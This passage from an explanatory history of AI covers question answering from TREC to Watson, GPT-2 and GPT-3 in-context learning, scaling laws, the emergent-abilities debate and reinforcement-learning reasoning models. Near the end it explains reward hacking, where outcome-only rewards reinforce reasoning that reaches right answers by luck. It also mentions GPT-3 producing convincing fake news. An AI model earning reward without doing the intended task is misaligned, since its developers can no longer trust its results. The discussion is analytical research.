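The main test of such systems was a track of TREC, an annual text-retrieval contest run by the US standards institute NIST. Systems could give five ranked answers to each question. A correct answer in first place earned 1 point, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3 and so on, and a miss earned nothing. The average over all questions is called the mean reciprocal rank.

*Data-Intensive Question Answering* (Brill, Lin and colleagues, 2001) reports that Microsoft's Redmond laboratory first entered the contest in 2001, with two versions of the program. Under strict marking, which required the cited document to support the answer, AskMSR scored 0.347 and had no correct answer among its five for 49.2% of questions. Under lenient marking, it scored 0.434 and missed 40%. AskMSR found its answers on the web and then had to look for a matching document in the contest's own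 collection, so it sometimes gave a right answer but cited a document that didn't support it.

Brill and his colleagues later ran an improved version on 500 questions from the previous year's contest. It scored 0.507 and had a correct answer in its top five for 61% of the questions. They judged that it would have placed near the top that year, though they had the advantage of working on old questions and had slightly adjusted the answer key to suit answers from the web.

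They also removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. The score fell to 0.416 without the filters and to 0.435 without the joining step. A version with no linguistic knowledge, using only the loose search, counting and joining, still scored 0.338. They reported that only one entry with similarly short answers in the original contest had been more accurate. Human knowledge about questions clearly helped, but it consisted of fifteen filters and some rewriting rules, compared with Cyc's million axioms.

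They attributed only 12% of the failures, about 23 of the 500 questions, to questions truly beyond the method's reach. Many of the other failures came from missing units ("how fast" needs miles per hour) or from correct answers that were absent from the key. This analysis may make the method look better than it is, because the contest consisted of short factual questions of the kind that people write about. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* gives the example of how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had. Probably no web page gave the answer, so AskMSR would have had nothing to count, but Cyc could infer it from a general rule about people.

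Later work partly supported the choice to search text. *Web-based Question Answering* (2015) retested AskMSR on historical TREC questions and found that search engines and the web had improved so much that the rewriting step was no longer necessary. Deeper analysis of the questions and search results was still critical, and a system that improved on AskMSR's analysis outperformed it.

Several groups were trying web-based question answering by 2001, so the approach was already known. Lenat had also expected machines to learn from online text, but only after people had supplied the common sense needed to understand it. A planner in 1990 who followed his reasoning would have tracked the number of axioms in Cyc, but the growth of the web turned out to matter more. Leaving a subject out of Cyc would have stopped it from answering questions about that subject, while stopping AskMSR from answering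 a question would have required removing the answer from every page that gave it.

### When to stay silent

In 2001 the contest's organisers stopped guaranteeing that every question had an answer in the collection. NIST's *Proceedings* (2001) explain that a system could return "NIL" if it found none. But where an answer did exist, a system that guessed wrong scored no worse than one that left a blank.

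Brill and his colleagues thought wrong answers would matter more to real users than they did in the contest, so they looked for ways to predict them. The wording of the question was a poor predictor on new questions. The score of the top answer was a better one, correlating at 0.363 with whether the program had found a correct answer. The number of summaries that came from exact phrases also helped. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.238 for questions with no such summaries and 0.628 for questions with 100 or more. Repetition helped the program find answers and also roughly indicated whether to trust them.

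*Jeopardy!* players have to make this judgement. Three contestants compete to answer each clue, and a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one wins. If a contestant has probability *p* of being right about a clue worth *v* dollars, the expected gain from answering is *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*. This is positive only when *p* is above one half, so a machine needs a reliable estimate of *p* to play well.

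### How Watson chose an answer

IBM had a question-answering system that had done well at TREC. In 2007 its researchers, led by David Ferrucci, spent about four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 old clues. It got 13% right when it answered all of them, and 47% right on the 5% where it was most confident. Strong human players answered perhaps half the clues in a game and got around 90% of those right.

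The team also compared a system that searched text with one that used databases of facts in a fixed format. The text search system answered more clues correctly, but its confidence estimates were a weak guide to which answers were right. The database system had better confidence estimates on the few clues it covered, but its accuracy dropped quickly beyond those. Clues were too varied for anyone to prepare a database for each kind. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found about 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country" or "cereal drink", and the 200 most common types covered less than half the clues.

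IBM's eventual design, DeepQA, analyses the clue without committing early to one interpretation, runs many searches over a large stored library of text, and collects a few hundred candidate answers. At this stage the right answer only needs to be somewhere among the candidates, and it was for about 85% of clues. The program then searches again for evidence about each promising candidate and rates that evidence with more than 50 separate scoring methods. One might check whether the candidate is the right type of thing, another whether the dates fit, and another how closely a passage matches the clue's grammar.

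A statistical model trained on old clues combines the scores into a confidence. In its simplest form the formula is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a score, each *w* is the weight training gave that score, and *b* is a constant. IBM illustrated the method with the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." Simple search favoured Bolivia, because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Suppose there are only three scores, for popularity in search results (weight 1), geography (weight 3) and matching passages (weight 2), and the constant is −3. If Bolivia scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, then *z* is −0.7 and the confidence is 33%. If Argentina scores 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, then *z* is 2.2 and the confidence is 90%. With these made-up numbers the program answers "Argentina", as the real one did. AskMSR, which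 relied on repetition, could easily have answered "Bolivia".

By the end of 2008 the system was answering about 70% of clues and getting about 70% of those right, but it needed two hours for a single clue on one processor. IBM spread the work over more than 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to a few seconds. In the match broadcast in February 2011, Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful players.

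Watson's winning margin exaggerates its advantage in knowledge. It received each clue as text and could press the buzzer with very consistent timing, and Jennings and Rutter often knew answers that they had no chance to give. Watson also made a famous mistake, answering "Toronto" to the final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". It had low confidence in that answer and bet only $947, but every contestant must answer the final clue.

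Watson searched text, but it also used databases of places, dates and types of things to check its candidate answers, along with a good deal of grammatical analysis. Cyc's supporters could fairly point to the Chile clue, where geographical knowledge corrected the answer suggested by newspapers. Yet looking up the answer in a curated database, the method closest to the old expectation, worked for fewer than 2% of clues.

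### Trouble in medicine

IBM then promoted Watson as an adviser to doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began a project in 2012 and put it on hold after spending about $62 million, without using the system to treat patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from a related product, Watson for Oncology. IBM agreed in 2022 to sell much of its health data business.

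Part of the trouble was managerial. The Texas auditors criticised contracts and payments and gave no opinion on the technology, and the hospital had changed its medical records system midway. But cancer treatment also lacks much of what made *Jeopardy!* suitable for search. A quiz clue has one agreed answer, which many texts repeat, whereas no document gives the right treatment for a patient with a particular combination of illnesses, test results and earlier treatments. Doctors record these details in abbreviations that vary between them, and specialists may disagree about the treatment. For Watson for Oncology, IBM relied heavily on doctors at one New York hospital, who supplied recommendations and invented cases for training. The system therefore reproduced one hospital's preferences, with few outcomes from real patients to test them against.

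### Answering from training or with a search tool

Language models now answer general questions in two main ways. They can answer directly from what they learned in training, or they can call a search tool. Nobody entered the learned facts one by one, and developers cannot simply read them off the weights. Models tend to recall a fact more reliably if it appeared often in the training text. When a model searches instead, it writes a query, the search engine returns passages, and the model writes an answer using them. This helps with recent or obscure facts, and readers can check the pages the model cites, but the model may still choose a bad page or misread what it finds.

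Cyc itself moved partly in this direction. According to Lenat and Marcus, by 2023 it looked up most plain facts online or in databases, and its hand-written store held mainly general rules. They suggested that logic systems and language models could check each other's answers.

It is still hard to get a model to decline questions it would answer wrongly. Testers can measure how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

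A high rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers, because it leaves out the questions that the model gets right. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives 12 wrong answers. One that answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gives 5. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in *Jeopardy!*, the first model wins by 68 points to 45. If a wrong answer loses ten times as many, the first model scores −40, which is worse than declining every question, and the second scores zero.

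## Many tasks learned from predicting the next word

In 2018, researchers usually trained a separate system for each language task, such as answering questions about a text, summarising news stories or translating, using worked examples collected for that task. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, could do all three to some degree after training only to predict the next token of ordinary text.

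### A dataset for every task

Under the older method, developers collected examples of correct behaviour on a task, trained a system to imitate them, and tested it on more examples of the same kind. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which introduced GPT-2, called this the "dominant approach". By 2018 many developers pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned a copy of it for each task. This saved them from designing a new network every time, but they still needed examples for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task.

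Some researchers were trying to train one system on many tasks at once. The two most ambitious attempts that Radford and colleagues knew of used 10 and 17 pairings of a dataset with a training goal. A system needs to see many tasks, perhaps hundreds or thousands, to generalise to new ones, and nobody was likely to build that many datasets by hand.

Radford and colleagues proposed using tasks that people demonstrate in passing when they write. One web page in their collection quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A model can predict "parfum" better if it can translate. In the notation used for Candide, a system built for one task estimates P(output | input), and a general system has to estimate P(output | input, task). Since people can write the task, the input and the output as one string of words, a good enough predictor of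 text would already be estimating the second probability. It was unclear whether any real model would become good enough, and early experiments had found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than with explicit training.

### GPT-2 and ten megabytes of French

OpenAI trained models of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text. The text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. OpenAI described its tests as "zero-shot", meaning the models had no training on data specific to the tasks.

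GPT-2, the largest of the four, had mixed results. On questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 examples. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news story. The summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the story, but without "TL;DR:" the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. On factual questions, GPT-2 was right 4.1% of the time, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that searched for the answer.

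The translation results surprised the researchers because they had removed non-English pages from the training text. When they checked, they found that about 10 megabytes of French remained. This was 0.025% of the total, and about 1/500 of the French that researchers normally used for translation systems that learned without translated pairs.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and phrases overlap with a human translation. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than a program that replaced each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, because, as with Candide, a good model of English made up for some of how little French it had learned. The best system that learned without translated pairs scored 33.5 on French into English, so GPT-2 was still a poor translator.

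Filtering the text probably made GPT-2 much worse at translating, but it did not remove the ability entirely. The researchers learned this only because they tested for translation, which they had no particular reason to expect.

### Setting the task in the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million weights, and gave every version 300 billion tokens of text. Brown and colleagues tested them in three ways, which differ in what the prompt contains. If the task is to translate *bread* into French, the prompts might be:

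- zero-shot, with only an instruction: "Translate English to French. bread ="
- one-shot, with a single example added: "Translate English to French. dog = chien, bread ="
- few-shot, with several examples, typically between 10 and 100: "dog = chien, cat = chat, house = maison, bread ="

In each case the model predicts the next token, as in training. After the bare instruction, the French word *pain* is a likely continuation, but the text might also continue with more English words or a remark about homework. After several pairs, almost anything except the French word would break the pattern, so the model gives *pain* a higher probability.

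Candide's Model 1 learned from pairs like *dog* and *chien* by changing its stored probabilities. GPT-3 can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, so the examples have no effect on later prompts. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. GPT-2's translation test also included example pairs in the prompt, so it was not zero-shot by their later definition.

Sometimes the examples mainly clarify what the tester wants. In a test called LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples, though a single example reduced its score to 72.5%. The smallest version did about 20 points worse with several examples than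 with none.

The few-shot results also show how differently tasks responded to size:

| Weights | Trivia questions right | Romanian to English (BLEU) | Three-digit additions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 1.3 | under 10% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 29.2 | under 10% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 37.0 | under 10% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 39.5 | 80.2% |

Trivia scores improved with each increase in model size, while translation made most of its gains among the smaller models. Addition hardly worked until the largest model. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that model's success, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Some of GPT-3's wrong answers also came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

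### What the loss predicts

The average of the penalty −log *p* over many tokens is called the loss. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that it falls smoothly as developers increase computation, following a power law. For GPT-3 and its smaller versions, the fitted curve is

loss = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048

where *C* is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second). GPT-3 used about 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. That is the penalty for giving the correct token a probability of about 18%. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or about 0.895, so it falls by roughly a tenth. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued, with at most a slight departure, over a range of computation a hundred times beyond the earlier data.

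The formula doesn't predict which tasks a model will be able to do. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, explains why in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3. Once a model has learned spelling, common phrases and basic grammar, its remaining errors are rare, but avoiding them may require knowledge or reasoning. If a model guesses at random between "he" and "she" where a reader would know the answer, its loss on that word is 0.69, the penalty for a probability of one half. If such a choice comes up once in a thousand tokens, learning to get it right every time lowers the average loss by only 0.0007, which is too little to notice on a graph.

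Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but the calculation compares a GPT-2 figure in bits with a GPT-3 figure in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, though the two figures were measured on different texts. The new abilities so came with an even smaller change in loss than Branwen suggested. By the same formula, a thousand times more computation would lower the loss to about 1.24. Branwen did not know what a model with that loss could do, and knew of nobody who did.

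### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. On the MMLU benchmark, for instance, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The list of emergent abilities eventually grew to 137, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

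GPT-3's own developers misjudged one task, a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and rewording the prompt did not help. According to Wei and colleagues, the developers suspected that the network's design or its training goal was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that design change, using about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

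In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while other measures show smooth and predictable change.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test counts it as correct only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability *q*, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*¹⁰.

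| Accuracy on each token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from about 11% to about 60%. Below 0.70, the score is close to zero. At 0.60, a model would more likely than not get every question wrong on a 100-question test. Researchers who plotted only the final score would see a flat line followed by a leap, even though the model had been improving steadily.

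Wei and colleagues had seen part of this. They warned that scoring by exact match could hide gradual improvement, and on six tasks they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling while the usual score stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a model to get a long string of tokens right.

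A multiple-choice score can still hide progress, since each answer counts as simply right or wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test with measures that give partial credit, including the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. With four options, a model that gives each one 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it gives the correct option 0.40 and the others 0.20 each, its score improves to 0.48, even though the wrong options together still have a probability of 0.60. With these measures too, performance began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

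Later evidence supports this. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks as they train. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in internal mechanism.

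*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still explains the dispute with a graph in which claimed abilities "evaporate" under a smoother measure. This explanation represents the 2023 argument fairly but leaves out the later results.

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jump may matter to a safety planner. If a harmful task has ten steps and fails unless all ten work, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95 becomes more than five times as likely to complete it. Tracking the smooth measure, the success rate on each step, could have given the planner advance warning.

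### Forecasting a score

Developers can now forecast the loss of a larger model quite well if the training recipe stays similar. To forecast abilities, they need a signal in smaller models that an ordinary test misses. Berti and colleagues list several methods. In PassUntil, a model attempts the same problem until it succeeds. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an ordinary test will usually record a zero, but repeated attempts let researchers estimate the rate and see whether it grows with scale. Another method, FLP, predicts the loss from the amount of computation used in training, and then the test score from the loss. Researchers can also use an easier, related task on which smaller models already make progress.

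These methods have limits. An ability may appear at a similar loss across several models, but finding that loss usually requires training a model that reaches it. Berti and colleagues also report that the link between loss and performance can break down completely on material unlike the training text. A flat average score can also mislead, because as models grow they may get worse at hard questions before they get better, which can cancel out their progress on easy ones.

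Chance can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. Models with the same design but different random starting weights may fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. As models grow, the share with the ability can rise gradually, even though any single model seems to acquire it in a jump. A forecaster could then estimate the probability that the next model will have the ability, but could not be sure from one small trial run whether it will.

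As of 2026, researchers can sometimes predict a model's score on an existing test. They have no comparable method for predicting an ability that nobody has written a test for. Translation would have been such an ability if OpenAI had not checked GPT-2's French. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, was more optimistic in Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, saying that researchers kept finding whatever measurable new abilities they looked for.

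### How in-context learning might work

The best-understood component is the induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens, and an induction head uses this to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dalrymple" and later says "Mrs" again. Another head has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dalrymple" carries a record of "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds "Dalrymple" by that record and makes it a more likely next word, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

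*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the main evidence. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was late in a passage than early in it. This difference was under 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it, and induction heads formed at the same time. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early in it.

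This is strong evidence about simple copying, but it can't fully explain what GPT-3 did. The improvement was about the same in models of every size, whereas only the largest version of GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers reliably. If GPT-3 followed the same timetable, its induction heads formed in the first 2% of its training.

A more ambitious explanation is that the network learns a learning procedure. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps, a process called gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer's calculations on the examples in its prompt can have the same effect as using gradient descent to fit a small temporary model to those examples. Nobody programmed their networks to do this. However, the clearest demonstrations used small networks and simple numerical problems, so a large language model may do something different when it translates.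 *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) cites rival work that likens the process to faster optimisation methods, and other work that traces it to the statistics of the training data. For example, ordinary text often repeats a rare name within one passage, so a model predicts better if it uses what came earlier. That could explain why training produces in-context learning, whichever calculation the model uses.

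Researchers also disagree about whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it met in training. Brown and colleagues left this open, but they tested some tasks that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In one, they inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% with examples. The examples evidently helped, though this result doesn't establish how.

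Berti and colleagues describe cases where in-context learning appears during training and later fades as the network comes to rely on another strategy. Testing a model halfway through training may therefore miss abilities it will gain later or record ones it will lose.

### Who expected it

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that larger networks, more data and more computation would be enough to produce increasingly general abilities. Branwen names a few people who took it seriously before the evidence was available, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and two OpenAI researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. In 1998, Moravec predicted that affordable computers would rival the human brain in processing power in the 2020s, and that AI would progress much faster once researchers could use them.

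This was a good forecast of the conditions for progress, but it did not identify text prediction as the route. Collobert and colleagues came closer in a 2011 paper. They noted that people predict English text only slightly better than simple statistical models do, and asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing that gap. Because they only posed the question, this hardly counts as a forecast. An experimental hint came in 2018, when Liu and colleagues found that a model they had trained to write Wikipedia articles had learned to translate names between languages. Radford and colleagues cite this as an inspiration.

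OpenAI's researchers have the best claim to have foreseen the result, since they spent a great deal of money on it. Before training GPT-3, they had the scaling curves for loss and thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve similarly. But that hypothesis was about a general trend, and Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear at the scale where they did.

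Many specialists had not expected scaling to achieve this. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in 2020 that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", citing the small gains that larger models were then making on LAMBADA. GPT-3 beat the previous record on that test by 18 points. According to Branwen, DeepMind, Google's London AI company, thought that researchers would have to find the right algorithms for general intelligence piece by piece before scaling them up. Even two years after GPT-3, few of the NLP researchers in the 2022 survey expected scaling alone to be enough for their field.

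Branwen's essay is not a neutral history, since Branwen was openly on the winning side by then and is scathing about the sceptics. But Branwen is frank about past mistakes. Branwen had expected the gains to tail off before 100 billion weights, and had long found the argument for text prediction logically sound but unconvincing, because the approach might have needed more text or computation than anyone could ever supply. That doubt was reasonable, and only an expensive experiment could settle it. Branwen was also badly wrong in predicting in the essay that GPT-3 was unlikely to persuade many organisations to change course, much less start an arms race.

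Brown and colleagues got GPT-3 to write convincing news articles without collecting fake ones to train it on. They put three real news articles in the prompt, added the headline and subtitle of a fourth, and had the model write the rest. Readers who had to tell the results from real articles were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. For the smallest version of the model, they were right 76% of the time. A planner who accepted the approach of 2018 would have looked for dangerous abilities in the datasets that developers were assembling. Someone worried about machine-written propaganda, for example, might have watched for a team collecting fake news stories to train a system on, and so missed this ability.

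## Reasoning learned by writing out steps and being rewarded for right answers

GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers, but it failed most problems that take several steps. In 2021 the best AI score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, was 6.9%. Many researchers expected machine reasoning to need symbolic logic, either alone or joined to a neural network. Scores rose instead because language models wrote out their working in ordinary words, and developers then trained them by rewarding attempts that ended in a right answer. In July 2025 two models that reasoned this way reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious contest for school students.

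### Logic, hybrids and formal proof

The Logic Theorist, a program Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Simon soon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. It took almost forty years, until a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. Programs like these apply exact rules to exact statements, so their conclusions are certain if the premises are true. But somebody has to turn the problem into symbols first, and the number of possible steps quickly becomes too large to search.

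A hybrid system uses a neural network to choose promising steps and a symbolic program to carry them out. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (January 2024), a symbolic engine deduced everything it could from a diagram. If that did not produce a proof, a language model suggested an extra point or line, and the engine tried again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, while an average gold medallist would solve 25.9. By April 2024, another team had solved 27 by adding an older algebraic method to AlphaGeometry.

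The best-known plan for Olympiad mathematics as a whole relied on formal proof. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, gives *m* + *n* as the number whose double is the sum, and has an arithmetic routine check that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A search program tries different steps at each point until Lean reports that nothing is left to prove. If there are 30 plausible steps at each point and the proof takes 20 steps, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ paths, so the program needs a good way to choose which to try first.

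The IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of researchers set in 2019, required this route. A system would receive the problems in Lean and have to answer in Lean, so nobody would need to grade a proof written in prose.

DeepMind came close to a gold medal in 2024 with AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the kind of search and reinforcement learning the company had used for chess and Go. AlphaProof looked for proofs in Lean and learned from the ones that Lean accepted. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages and that the computation took two to three days. Contestants get two sessions of four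 and a half hours.

Even in mid-2025, formal proof looked like the stronger route to IMO gold. A forecast from shortly before that year's contest gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, from the same weeks, noted that AlphaProof was designed to write rigorous proofs, whereas language models had trained mostly on problems with short answers and were worse at proofs. It also noted that AlphaProof had relied largely on brute force for the one very hard problem it solved in 2024.

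### Working written out in words

Meanwhile, people playing with GPT-3 had found that it could solve mathematics problems it had just got wrong if they asked it to show its working before giving the answer. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* traces this much simpler technique to anonymous posters on the forum 4chan in late 2020.

Maxwell Nye and others at Google studied the idea in 2021 under the name "scratchpad", using examples that included intermediate steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and other Google researchers called their version chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, rose from 18% to 57%. A few months later another group found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on the same test from 10% to 41%, with no change to the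 model's weights.

Writing out steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a model has to multiply 47 by 36 and answer at once, it can do very little computation to find the result. If it first writes that 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, those numbers become part of its input, and it only has to add them. Andresen compares this to scratch paper, which saves a person from holding every number in their head. Small steps like these also appear much more often in the training text than the full product.

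Suppose a model writes some reasoning *r* before it gives an answer *a* to a question *q*. The total probability of that answer is

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

where the sum covers every line of reasoning the model might write. One attempt samples a single line of reasoning. If the model makes many attempts and the most common answer wins, the result is usually the answer with the highest total probability. For example, a model might reach the right answer in 40% of its attempts and no particular wrong answer in more than 10%. A single attempt then fails more often than not, but a vote over a hundred attempts will almost always be right.

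Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, used such a vote in June 2022. It scored about 34% on MATH with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with voting.

Prompting and voting did little to make each step more reliable, so long solutions still tended to contain mistakes. Models in 2022 seldom checked their earlier steps, having learned from text that mostly shows finished solutions without the false starts.

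### Rewarding right answers

OpenAI found a way past this in mid-2023 with a project called RLSlow. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist, describes the project as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". The results gave the researchers confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime.

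The public learned of the method more than a year later, when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. On the AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 and 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in much more detail when it released R1 in January 2025.

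Developers had already used reinforcement learning on language models, mostly with people's preferences as the reward. They trained a second network to predict which answer people would prefer, and it supplied the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that many reasoning tasks need no such judge, because a program can check the result. DeepSeek's method works like this:

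1. The training program picks a problem with a known answer, which the model does not see.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with its reasoning between two markers and its final answer in a box.
3. The program compares each boxed answer with the known one. In the basic version, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
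4. The program compares each attempt with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
5. The program changes the weights slightly, so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative one become less likely. Then it picks another problem.

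Suppose the problem is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 2 or of 5, but not of both?" There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and 10 numbers are in both groups. The model makes eight attempts:

| Working | Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 and 20 | 70 | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Adds them and subtracts 10 once | 60 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Adds them and subtracts 10 twice | 50 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
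| Counts the even numbers and forgets the fives | 50 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or 1.73. For simplicity, treat the four kinds of working as four options, which the model chooses with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A training step of a convenient size changes these to about 42%, 24%, 17% and 17%, which raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 34%.

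This step strengthens the careless method in the last row as much as the correct one, because the program checks only the answer. Other problems help distinguish the two methods. If the question is about 3 and 5 instead, the correct method gives 41 and the careless one gives 33.

A fixed check on answers is harder to fool than a network that imitates people's preferences, but it still rewards lucky answers. This kind of training therefore does not fully prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, although *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) credits it with doing so. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined the written reasoning itself, partly by having a second model try to work out the answer from it, and concluded that rewarding answers alone does not ensure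 that the reasoning supports the answer or causes it.

DeepSeek gave a second reward, with the same weight, for using the right format, but did not grade the reasoning. In its R1-Zero experiment, it applied this training directly to a base model, without first training the model on worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its results and try other approaches. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the best-known example, an "aha moment" in which a model spontaneously starts to reconsider its own work.

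*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that nobody programmed this behaviour. An attempt that happens to include a check is right more often, so training makes checks more common. R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began R1's training with some readable examples.

### Forecasts for MATH

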